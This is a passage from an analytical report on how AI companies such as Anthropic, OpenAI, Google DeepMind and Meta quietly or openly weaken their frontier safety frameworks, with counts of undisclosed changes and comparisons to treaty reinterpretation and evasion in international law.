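Sometimes a company's own account of its revisions stated the change plainly. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and its changelog gave both phrases. Microsoft's changelog was less specific. The company used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. The changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", shows that the frequency changed but not that it halved. Zhu calls this a partial announcement. A change counts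 as silent if the account did not mention even the general type of commitment that changed. The new text is still public in such cases, and calling a change silent does not imply anything about the company's motives.

Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number that were silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

strict silent revision rate = (*P* + *S*) / *M*

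lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

The lenient rate counts partial announcements as announcements, while the strict rate does not. The difference between them, *P* / *M*, is the share of changes for which the company pointed readers to roughly the right place but left them to find the change themselves.

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the first and second versions of its Preparedness Framework. In its account of the changes, it fully announced 18, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate, which counts both the partly announced changes and those left out, is (14 + 10) / 42, or 57 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only those left out, is 10 / 42, or 24 per cent.

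### What the count found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. The other four, all from xAI, came with none, so they have no rate.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
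| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Under the strict reading, 252 of the 392 changes were silent. This total excludes xAI, which explained none of its changes, so it makes the industry look slightly better. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71 per cent and the lenient rate 43 per cent. The total also excludes five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, and this has the opposite effect.

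Companies that wrote longer accounts of their revisions did not clearly disclose a larger share of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and still left two-thirds of the changes undisclosed under the strict reading. Companies that listed more separate items tended to disclose a larger share, though eight revisions are too few to be confident of that.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments that the study found, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Under the strict reading, 70 per cent of these 230 changes were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

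Zhu considers two explanations for what changelogs leave out. The first is that the people who write them may think of a revision in terms of its themes and lose track of the individual commitments. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why loosening goes unmentioned more often. The second is that organisations like to display new safety measures and say less about the ones they drop. Staff could do this without meaning to hide anything, for example because they are proud of the new measures.

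### How much weight the figures can bear

The 75 per cent figure excludes 173 commitments that appeared for the first time, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these count as changes for the better, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of the total. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a dropped promise to pause training counts the same as a dropped committee name. Zhu also coded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding those mixed cases lowers the share from 75 to 70 per cent. Some weakened commitments still cover the same models, so not every weakening is a narrowing.

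A more serious problem is that Zhu coded the changes alone, with AI language models as assistants and as the only independent check. All of them were Anthropic's Claude models, even though Anthropic's frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes. Two of the models recoded a sample of fifty rows, and their agreement with Zhu was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a company had announced it. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

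Most of these disagreements were about where full announcement ends and partial announcement begins. The line between partial announcement and silence was also hard to draw. The lenient rate was 53 per cent in an earlier round of coding, but fell to 30 per cent after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and many changes moved from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. It is fairly safe to conclude that most material changes are hard to identify from the companies' accounts, but another coder could easily arrive at a lenient rate quite different from 30 per cent.

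The finding that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings also depends on the strict reading. Under the lenient one, 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Companies left weakenings out of their accounts entirely only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they were more often vague about weakenings. The gap under the strict reading appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons rest on very few strengthenings, with only two in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's version 3.0.

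The rates also depend on the unit of counting. A company that mentions a group of commitments in one line looks worse if the coder splits the group into three. When Zhu counted changed sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. No comparable figure exists for bank rules or aviation manuals, so nobody knows whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

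### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled Beta, in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version came with a change log of twelve items and a page of reasons. One reason was that OpenAI was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

The change log has no entry for a footnote about models that OpenAI makes from its earlier ones. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further on selected examples, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Under the footnote, if the original model did not reach the High threshold, models made from it "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to think that capability has increased significantly.

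This is a sensible way to save effort, because a compressed copy of a harmless model will nearly always be harmless, and testing every copy in full would take time away from riskier models. The framework also covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But companies usually learn of an unexpected increase by running the tests, and the footnote removes the usual reason to run them. The risk is greatest when the original model fell just short of the threshold and further training in biology or hacking could push its successor over it.

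OpenAI also changed its promise about outside testers. The Beta version promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Version 2 promises independent evaluation only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items mentions this change. Outside testers may have had access to just as many models afterwards, but a government institute that was refused access could no longer say that OpenAI had broken its promise.

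OpenAI disclosed other reductions in its change log and explained them, which lets critics dispute its reasons. It said that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework and was moving nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for research. According to OpenAI, the framework deals only with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and persuasion did not fit its criteria. It argued that nuclear weapons require scarce materials and classified knowledge that it could not fully study.

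The most disputed addition lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

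The argument for this rests on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what is already available. If anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing the same request on ChatGPT may inconvenience honest users and stop few attackers. But the third condition requires little. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI's would have to stop only slightly more than half, and a third company with a similar clause could then compare itself with either of them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found similar provisions at several developers and reports the worry that together they could lower standards across the industry. It also reports the response of the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead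 with weaker protections.

Zhu counts the rival clause as announced, which seems generous, because under Zhu's own rules an account that gives the subject of a change but not its direction is only a partial announcement. In item eleven of the change log, OpenAI offers to "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outlines an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company releases a dangerous system. Someone who read only that item would learn that OpenAI had a plan for careless rivals, but probably not that the plan let OpenAI require less of itself.

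### The number Google DeepMind dropped

AI developers watch for the danger that an AI system will speed up AI research so much that people can no longer keep track of it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for this. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it applies to a model that "has been used" this way, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

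The new wording no longer gives a number. Under the old text, an outsider who estimated that the rate of AI progress had doubled could say that the threshold was near. Under the new text, DeepMind can reply that a doubling is not substantial, or that "historical rates" include the recent years of fast progress. The announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened". Version 2.0 did not strictly commit DeepMind to a doubling either, because it introduced that figure with "e.g."

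The removal of "can" from the threshold may matter more than the removal of the number. A threshold based on what a model can do lets a company act before anyone has used the model for that purpose. Read literally, the new threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was meant to score frameworks at a single point in time, but DeepMind and xAI revised theirs during the study, so it also compares the versions. DeepMind had promised that its safety cases, the documents arguing that a model is safe enough, "will be updated", but the revised framework says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind also replaced the names of three councils that could review its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and added a provision that lets it consider how little risk its model adds to what competitors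 have already released. These changes lowered DeepMind's scores on several criteria.

xAI's revision of August 2025 was similar. A commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards disappeared. What remained was a statement that xAI "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases became a statement that it might.

The researchers warn that a company can simplify its public document while improving its internal practices, and that some of the original promises may have been badly designed. If the company doesn't explain a change, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it fixed a flawed promise or weakened its commitments.

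DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 from April 2026, was better. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments, six weakened ones and eleven additions. The company's account of the revision had the lowest strict rate of the eight, but it fully identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones.

### Two words missing from Meta's framework

A company can also revise a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with a changed one under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as correcting a surname or repairing a link.

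Meta narrowed its safety framework without changing the version number. The framework of February 2025 applied, like the Seoul commitments, to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The file that Meta posted in March 2025 omitted the words "match or" but was still labelled version 1.1, so two different texts had the same name and number. Because the phrase defined the scope of the whole document, the framework no longer covered a model exactly as capable as the best on the market. Few models are exactly equal to the best, so the practical effect may have been small, and Meta may have regarded the edit as tidying.

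### Anthropic's promises about the next level

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a framework. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale on which more dangerous models need stronger protections. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3. It promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would not build models faster than it could work out how to make them safe.

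In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The online publication Obsolete pointed out, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the current policy had no full definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy, which had promised to define each standard in advance, was outdated. Anthropic had dropped that requirement in October 2024, when it revised the policy so that the levels referred to sets of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to a threshold.

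Obsolete had to qualify its claim that Anthropic had "quietly" dropped a promise. Anthropic's main list of versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. The journalists had a good case that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but a weaker one that it had hidden this.

They could more fairly have made the second charge about another edit in the October 2024 revision. The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. Version 2.0 said that if Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and one other officer could approve substitute measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in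 the company's account. Version 2.0 kept some duties to pause training but dropped the general one, more than a year before newspapers reported that Anthropic was abandoning its pause commitment.

Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, also changed which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to keep out. Anthropic first applied the standard to a model about a week later. The timing invited suspicion, but Anthropic published a redline showing exactly what the revision changed.

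### Giving up the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, went much further and dropped two promises. Under version 2.2, if a model in training turned out to be too capable for Anthropic's security, the company promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It had also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. Anthropic now commits to delay development only if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

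Anthropic announced this and argued for it at length, partly on the grounds that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. It had already acknowledged this difficulty in its older policy, which required a full assessment after six months of improvements to a model. Anthropic counted months, it said, because it had no better way to measure the improvements. It had also placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not tell whether the model belonged there. A duty to stop at a capability threshold is hard to apply when the company cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

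Anthropic's other reason was that if it stopped alone, competitors, perhaps less careful ones, would build the dangerous models anyway, and it would lose its influence over how the industry handles them. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and described the new commitments as "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

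Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, listed version 3.0 among the actions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. He complained that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting California's law and delaying its model Mythos.

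The difficulty of measuring danger is a good reason to redesign a threshold but a poorer reason to remove the consequences of crossing it, since a company that is unsure how dangerous its model is has, if anything, more cause to wait. Competition is a better argument, because a pause by one company may achieve little. But Anthropic also had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and the pledge was valuable to outsiders because it did not depend on what those competitors did. Every other developer can now cite competition as a reason not to stop.

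The commitment to delay still exists, but its new condition is also so demanding that it may hardly ever be met. Amodei himself has described leading American AI companies as often only a few months apart, which leaves little room for a significant lead.

### Open abandonment and silent narrowing in one document

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites version 3.0 as evidence that a company can change its framework transparently. That is fair in the case of the pause, because Anthropic said what it was giving up and why, its critics replied within days, and readers could judge for themselves.

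The same revision also made changes that Anthropic did not disclose in its announcement. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2 but that it did not yet understand well enough to set a threshold for. The list was a way to extend the policy to new dangers, and version 3.0 dropped it. Another rule had required a full assessment whenever a model's effective training computation grew fourfold. Anthropic announced its replacement, a risk report every three to six months, without saying that the fourfold trigger had been removed.

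The abandoned pause was almost certainly the more important loss, so a change can do harm even when the company announces it. But an announcement gives outsiders a chance to object, or at least to stop relying on the promise. A government that had counted on Anthropic's list of poorly understood capabilities would not have known to look elsewhere.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by publishing a redline, a copy with the changes marked, as it did for five of its seven revisions. Zhu tested what a redline adds by tracing the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Readers who had only the company's prose accounts would have missed two of them under the strict reading. Version 3.0, the largest revision, had no redline, perhaps because a marked-up copy of a heavily rewritten document is hard to read.

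### A second framework for the regulators

Some of what Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy went into its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. The framework's section on revisions follows the law's wording closely and adds a promise to publish a changelog.

Having two documents makes it harder to tell what Anthropic has promised. Version 2.2 of the policy called for plans to audit the company's security programme, including a check on samples of its controls and broad, independent testing by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". The nearest passage is now in the compliance framework, where "security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed". Part of the commitment survives in less detail, but Anthropic did not say where to find it in the announcement of version 3.0.

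Calvin called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the main policy and objected that it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. A company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has an ordinary reason to keep two documents. It will want to include only commitments it is sure it can keep in the version the state enforces, and it may be more ambitious in the other if falling short carries no penalty. The drawback is that the better-known document, which shapes the company's reputation, may not be the one a court would apply. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

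The changelog in Anthropic's compliance framework covers four versions, but the site that hosts the framework no longer has the texts of the first three, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of what it changed. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the risk levels in all four of its categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". It revised the threshold for automated AI research in June and again in July. None of these entries shows whether the thresholds went up or down. That omission is important for automated research because Anthropic's models have been doing a growing share of that work.

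### Tightening since the summer of 2026

Anthropic published four more versions of its policy between April and July 2026, up to version 3.4, each with a redline showing the changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a chapter on changes to the policy since the last report, including new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic also keeps a list of safety goals with target dates, and it archives the original wording of any goal it completes or substantially alters. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, set in February 2026, was to build by January 2027 an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October,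 and the archive still has the February text, so readers can compare the claim with the target. If Anthropic kept the old versions of its compliance framework in the same way, outsiders could check those too.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before such training. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

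Anthropic thus paused alone nine months after giving up its promise to do so, which shows that a company's framework is an unreliable guide to its conduct. The pause also weakens the claim that it is pointless for one developer to pause, although six weeks is short enough that Anthropic may have expected to keep its position relative to competitors. But the pause seems to have been voluntary, since going ahead with training in November would not have clearly broken any of Anthropic's commitments.

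In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for hacking, seemingly before it had finished the update. OpenAI had not promised to finish it first, and a rushed framework might have been worse than a late one, but the company had to handle its most dangerous model so far under rules it already considered out of date.

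OpenAI's practices have become stricter since. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not yet meet its standards. The monitoring provides much of the protection that critics had wanted for GPT-5.3-Codex. So far, though, OpenAI has described these measures in a blog post. If it leaves them out of the rewritten framework, it could drop them later without revising the framework.

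## Why parties narrow a commitment instead of leaving or renegotiating it

A party that finds a commitment too burdensome can leave it, renegotiate it, break it openly or reinterpret it. Governments often try more than one. Japan relied on the whaling treaty's research exception for three decades before it left, and the United States spent about three years trying to renegotiate the missile guidelines before it reinterpreted them on its own.

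### What each way out costs

In an invented example, a government now wants to test a weapon that a treaty forbids it to test. Leaving the treaty would do the government 10 units of harm, which include angering allies and losing everything else the treaty provides. Renegotiating would do 6 units of harm, mostly through delay and concessions. Openly breaching the treaty would bring a penalty of 10. Reinterpreting the treaty would do only 1 unit of harm, from legal work and some embarrassment, but a court, legislature or other authority may reject the new reading, and the government would then incur the penalty of 10 as well.

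If the chance of rejection is *p*, the expected cost of rereading is 1 + 10*p*.

| Chance of rejection | Expected cost of rereading | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1 + 3 = 4 | Rereading |
| 50 per cent | 1 + 5 = 6 | Rereading and renegotiating cost the same |
| 80 per cent | 1 + 8 = 9 | Renegotiating |

The government switches to renegotiation when the chance that its new interpretation will be rejected passes 50 per cent. If one stubborn party could hold up any amendment, the burden of renegotiating might rise from 6 to 9, and the government would then reinterpret the treaty whenever the chance of rejection was below 80 per cent. Governments are therefore more likely to reinterpret a treaty that is hard to amend, even if they would have preferred an agreed change. Where no authority can reject an interpretation, the burden of reinterpreting is only 1, so the government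 always chooses it. A company that interprets its own safety framework is often close to that position.

The government in the example doesn't care which reading is correct. But one that sincerely believed its new reading might make the same choice at the same odds, so the choice is weak evidence of a government's motives.

### Unclear text or costly duties

Governments may not calculate like this very often. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom set out to violate a treaty, and that apparent violations more often come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society. They treat these as defences, which a state must raise in good faith.

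They also offer a reason why officials who dislike a treaty argue about its meaning. Bureaucracies run on rules, and once a treaty is in force, following it is normal. An official therefore has to do much more persuading to propose breaking the treaty than to propose a different definition, which is an ordinary office argument.

Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. They assume that states tend to comply because they find this more useful than the opposite assumption. Their point about limited capacity explains little narrowing, since a state that can't afford to clean up its power stations will miss its target however it reads the treaty. Their argument helps explain narrowing mainly through its point about ambiguous treaty language.

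Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply that compliance looks good because states tend to sign treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. In their analogy, school orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes at concerts than others do. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because those orchestras may have switched to easier music. The more a treaty requires its parties to change what they would have done, the more they gain by cheating.

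In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country would punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Even with permanent punishment, the deepest cut that would hold is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the overall result shows why a good record under an easy treaty is a poor guide to behaviour under a demanding one.

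Downs and his colleagues also test the ambiguity argument on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The treaty left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, so some disputes over Japan's Pacific islands may have been honest disagreements. But ambiguity can't explain why Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent larger than announced.

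The two explanations predict different patterns. If unclear wording is the main cause, disputes should mostly concern vague clauses, and parties should sometimes discover that they owe more than they had thought. If the burden of compliance is the main cause, new readings should appear when a duty becomes burdensome, and they should nearly always reduce it. The ABM Treaty fits both explanations in part, because its text was unclear but the Reagan administration adopted the new reading only after the president wanted weapons in space. Japan's whaling fits the burden explanation better, because the court's clarification led Japan to adopt a better-documented programme and eventually to withdraw. A party seems more likely to reinterpret a clause that is unclear, and to do so when complying with it becomes burdensome.

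AI safety frameworks are difficult to judge by their early record. A promise to pause if a model becomes dangerous is very easy to keep while models are harmless, but becomes extremely demanding when a model approaches the threshold. A company can keep such a promise for years before anyone learns whether it would pause when required.

### Keeping the letter of a promise

Some governments obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The political scientist Zoltán Búzás calls this evasion. *Evading international law* (2017) describes it as a false positive, because it looks like genuine compliance but can have the same effect as a violation.

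In 2001 Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport, with the Czech government's agreement. The officers turned away passengers they thought would claim asylum, most of them Czech Roma. The Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country, and these passengers had not yet left theirs. British courts accepted that the convention did not protect them, although in 2004 the House of Lords found that the operation had discriminated against Roma on racial grounds.

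The US Supreme Court had to read a territorial limit into the Refugee Convention's ban on returning refugees. For Britain, the convention's definition of a refugee already contained a territorial limit, so Britain moved its border checks to a place the convention had never covered. This did not strictly narrow the convention, but it meant that fewer people obtained its protection.

Trade officials have done the same. The main trade agreement of the time forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement", in which Japanese companies promised to limit their sales and the United States imposed no official quota. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules.

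Búzás expects evasion when a government faces one group that wants it to ignore a duty and another that would punish an open violation. An AI company can face similar pressures if its investors want a quick release and the public expects safety tests first. Calling the release "experimental" may satisfy the investors without clearly breaking the company's safety pledge.

### Disputes over application, and rules left to go stale

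How a dispute affects a rule may depend on what the parties disagree about. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who study international norms, distinguish disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case from disputes over whether it is valid at all. They argue that disputes over validity are likely to weaken a norm, while disputes over application can strengthen it because both sides still accept it and may end up making it clearer.

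The ban on torture developed partly through disputes over how it applied. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* describes how European human rights institutions defined torture in the 1960s and 1970s while dealing with cases against Greece and the United Kingdom. This required somebody to rule on the cases. OpenAI and its critics also disagreed about how a commitment applied when they argued over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but no court or regulator has publicly settled the question, so the argument has clarified very little.

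Anthropic questioned validity in version 3.0 of its policy by arguing that a developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do. By this theory, the revision should damage the norm more than OpenAI's reading did. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports that Anthropic introduced. However, people can answer an open challenge to a rule, while a series of small disputes about its application might leave the rule respected but requiring almost nothing.

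A rule can also lose its effect because nobody updates it. In their work on how welfare states change, Jacob Hacker, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen distinguish conversion, in which people redirect an existing rule to a new purpose, from drift, in which the rule stays the same while circumstances change. The American minimum wage drifted in this sense, because Congress left the federal rate at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2024 while prices rose by more than 40 per cent.

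Critics of Japan's research whaling in effect accused the country of conversion. The computation thresholds for AI models can drift, as more efficient training lets equally capable models fall below them. For a party that benefits from drift, allowing it is even easier than reinterpreting the commitment, because the party can do nothing or quietly oppose an update and never has to defend a new interpretation.

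### The pressure to find nothing dangerous

An AI developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. As Gallagher reports, he wrote that the older policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky had felt this pressure, but he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

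A company that gives in to this pressure can leave the threshold's wording and accepted meaning unchanged and find that its model falls just below the threshold. Outsiders can compare two versions of a framework, but they seldom have enough access to the model to dispute that finding.

Karnofsky's account is credible partly because it does not flatter his employer, but it also supports the revision he had argued for, so he has a stake in it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so he is a better source on how they worked than on what the company had meant by them.

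Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind very expensive training runs would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, later gave a similar reason, telling TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

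Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three choices if it could not provide the required safeguards in time. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause. In 2023 that clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but in the second version it applied whenever a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Or Anthropic could have dropped the promise openly, which they prefer. They say the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot.

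Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and never found that a model triggered it. Preventing that is one of the better arguments for version 3.0, because a company can report danger more honestly if the report will not force it to stop. But the report then has less effect on what the company does. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

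### Narrowing that nobody planned

A commitment can shrink without anyone deciding to weaken it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, and attributed it to what she called structural secrecy. In a specialised organisation, each group sees only its own work, so nobody sees how far the whole organisation has departed from its standards. At an AI company, a product team might call one release experimental while engineers treat another as a minor update and a lawyer approves a narrow definition. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but no one would have checked how much they narrowed the commitment together.

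John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a different process, which sociologists call decoupling. An organisation shows outsiders a formal structure but does its daily work differently. A company might sincerely value its safety framework as a statement of principle while scheduling releases to meet commercial needs.

Zhu drew on these two theories to explain what AI companies leave out when they describe their revisions. Structural secrecy fits the many descriptions that are vague and thematic. Decoupling fits the finding that, under the strict count, companies were more often silent about commitments they had weakened. Both processes may be involved.

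### The case for flexibility

Holding every party to the original text can make things worse. Formal amendment is slow, and Chayes and Chayes point out that a dissatisfied party can block it. Some treaties therefore give one of their bodies the power to interpret them. The International Monetary Fund used such a power to decide whether it could tie its loans to a borrower's economic performance. If a treaty can't adapt, a party that objects to one part of it may leave altogether and end all the limits, as the United States eventually did with the ABM Treaty.

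More precise drafting solves only part of the problem. A detailed list suggests that anything it omits is allowed, and a long text may be so complicated that only a few experts can understand or exploit it. The North Atlantic Treaty, by contrast, has lasted since 1949 with a very general duty to maintain the capacity to resist attack.

Some early AI pledges were also badly calibrated. Karnofsky says their drafters worked out which safeguards would make the risk low but didn't ask closely enough whether a company could build them in time. The standards for Anthropic's next levels seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the standards that quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

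He contrasts this with a target he thinks did work, Anthropic's promise to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Keeping that promise was difficult but achievable, and it required many departments to cooperate. He believes the company would not have done as well without the policy.

The impossible security target is good evidence of poor planning, but it does not by itself justify dropping the commitment to pause, because the old policy called for a pause precisely when the safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky's argument therefore also depends on his claim that a pause by one company would do little good. He thinks some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He also expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its model is safe nor persuade others that it is dangerous, so a company that paused might appear to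 be raising a false alarm. If he is wrong about how others would react, the case for removing the commitment is much weaker.

Flexibility is also easier to defend if the party advertised it from the start. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that it had "always intended" the policy to be a living document. Earlier versions did reserve the right to make changes, but Williams and Freund say Anthropic had given many people the impression that the promise to pause was binding, and had failed to correct them.

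### Telling learning from self-interest

A change made close to a release looks suspicious. xAI exempted its coding model from the honesty limit about a week after publishing the limit, and OpenAI explained its autonomy condition in the safety report for the first model the clause affected. But people often discover that a clause is unclear when they first have to apply it, and a company that releases a model every month will make nearly all its revisions close to a release. A change made before the duty becomes urgent is easier to trust. Karnofsky had argued for the new policy for about a year and thought that waiting until the last possible moment would send a worse signal.

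The direction of a party's changes is more informative when there are many of them. A party learning from experience should occasionally discover that a promise was too weak. Most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened them, although an overambitious first version could produce the same pattern.

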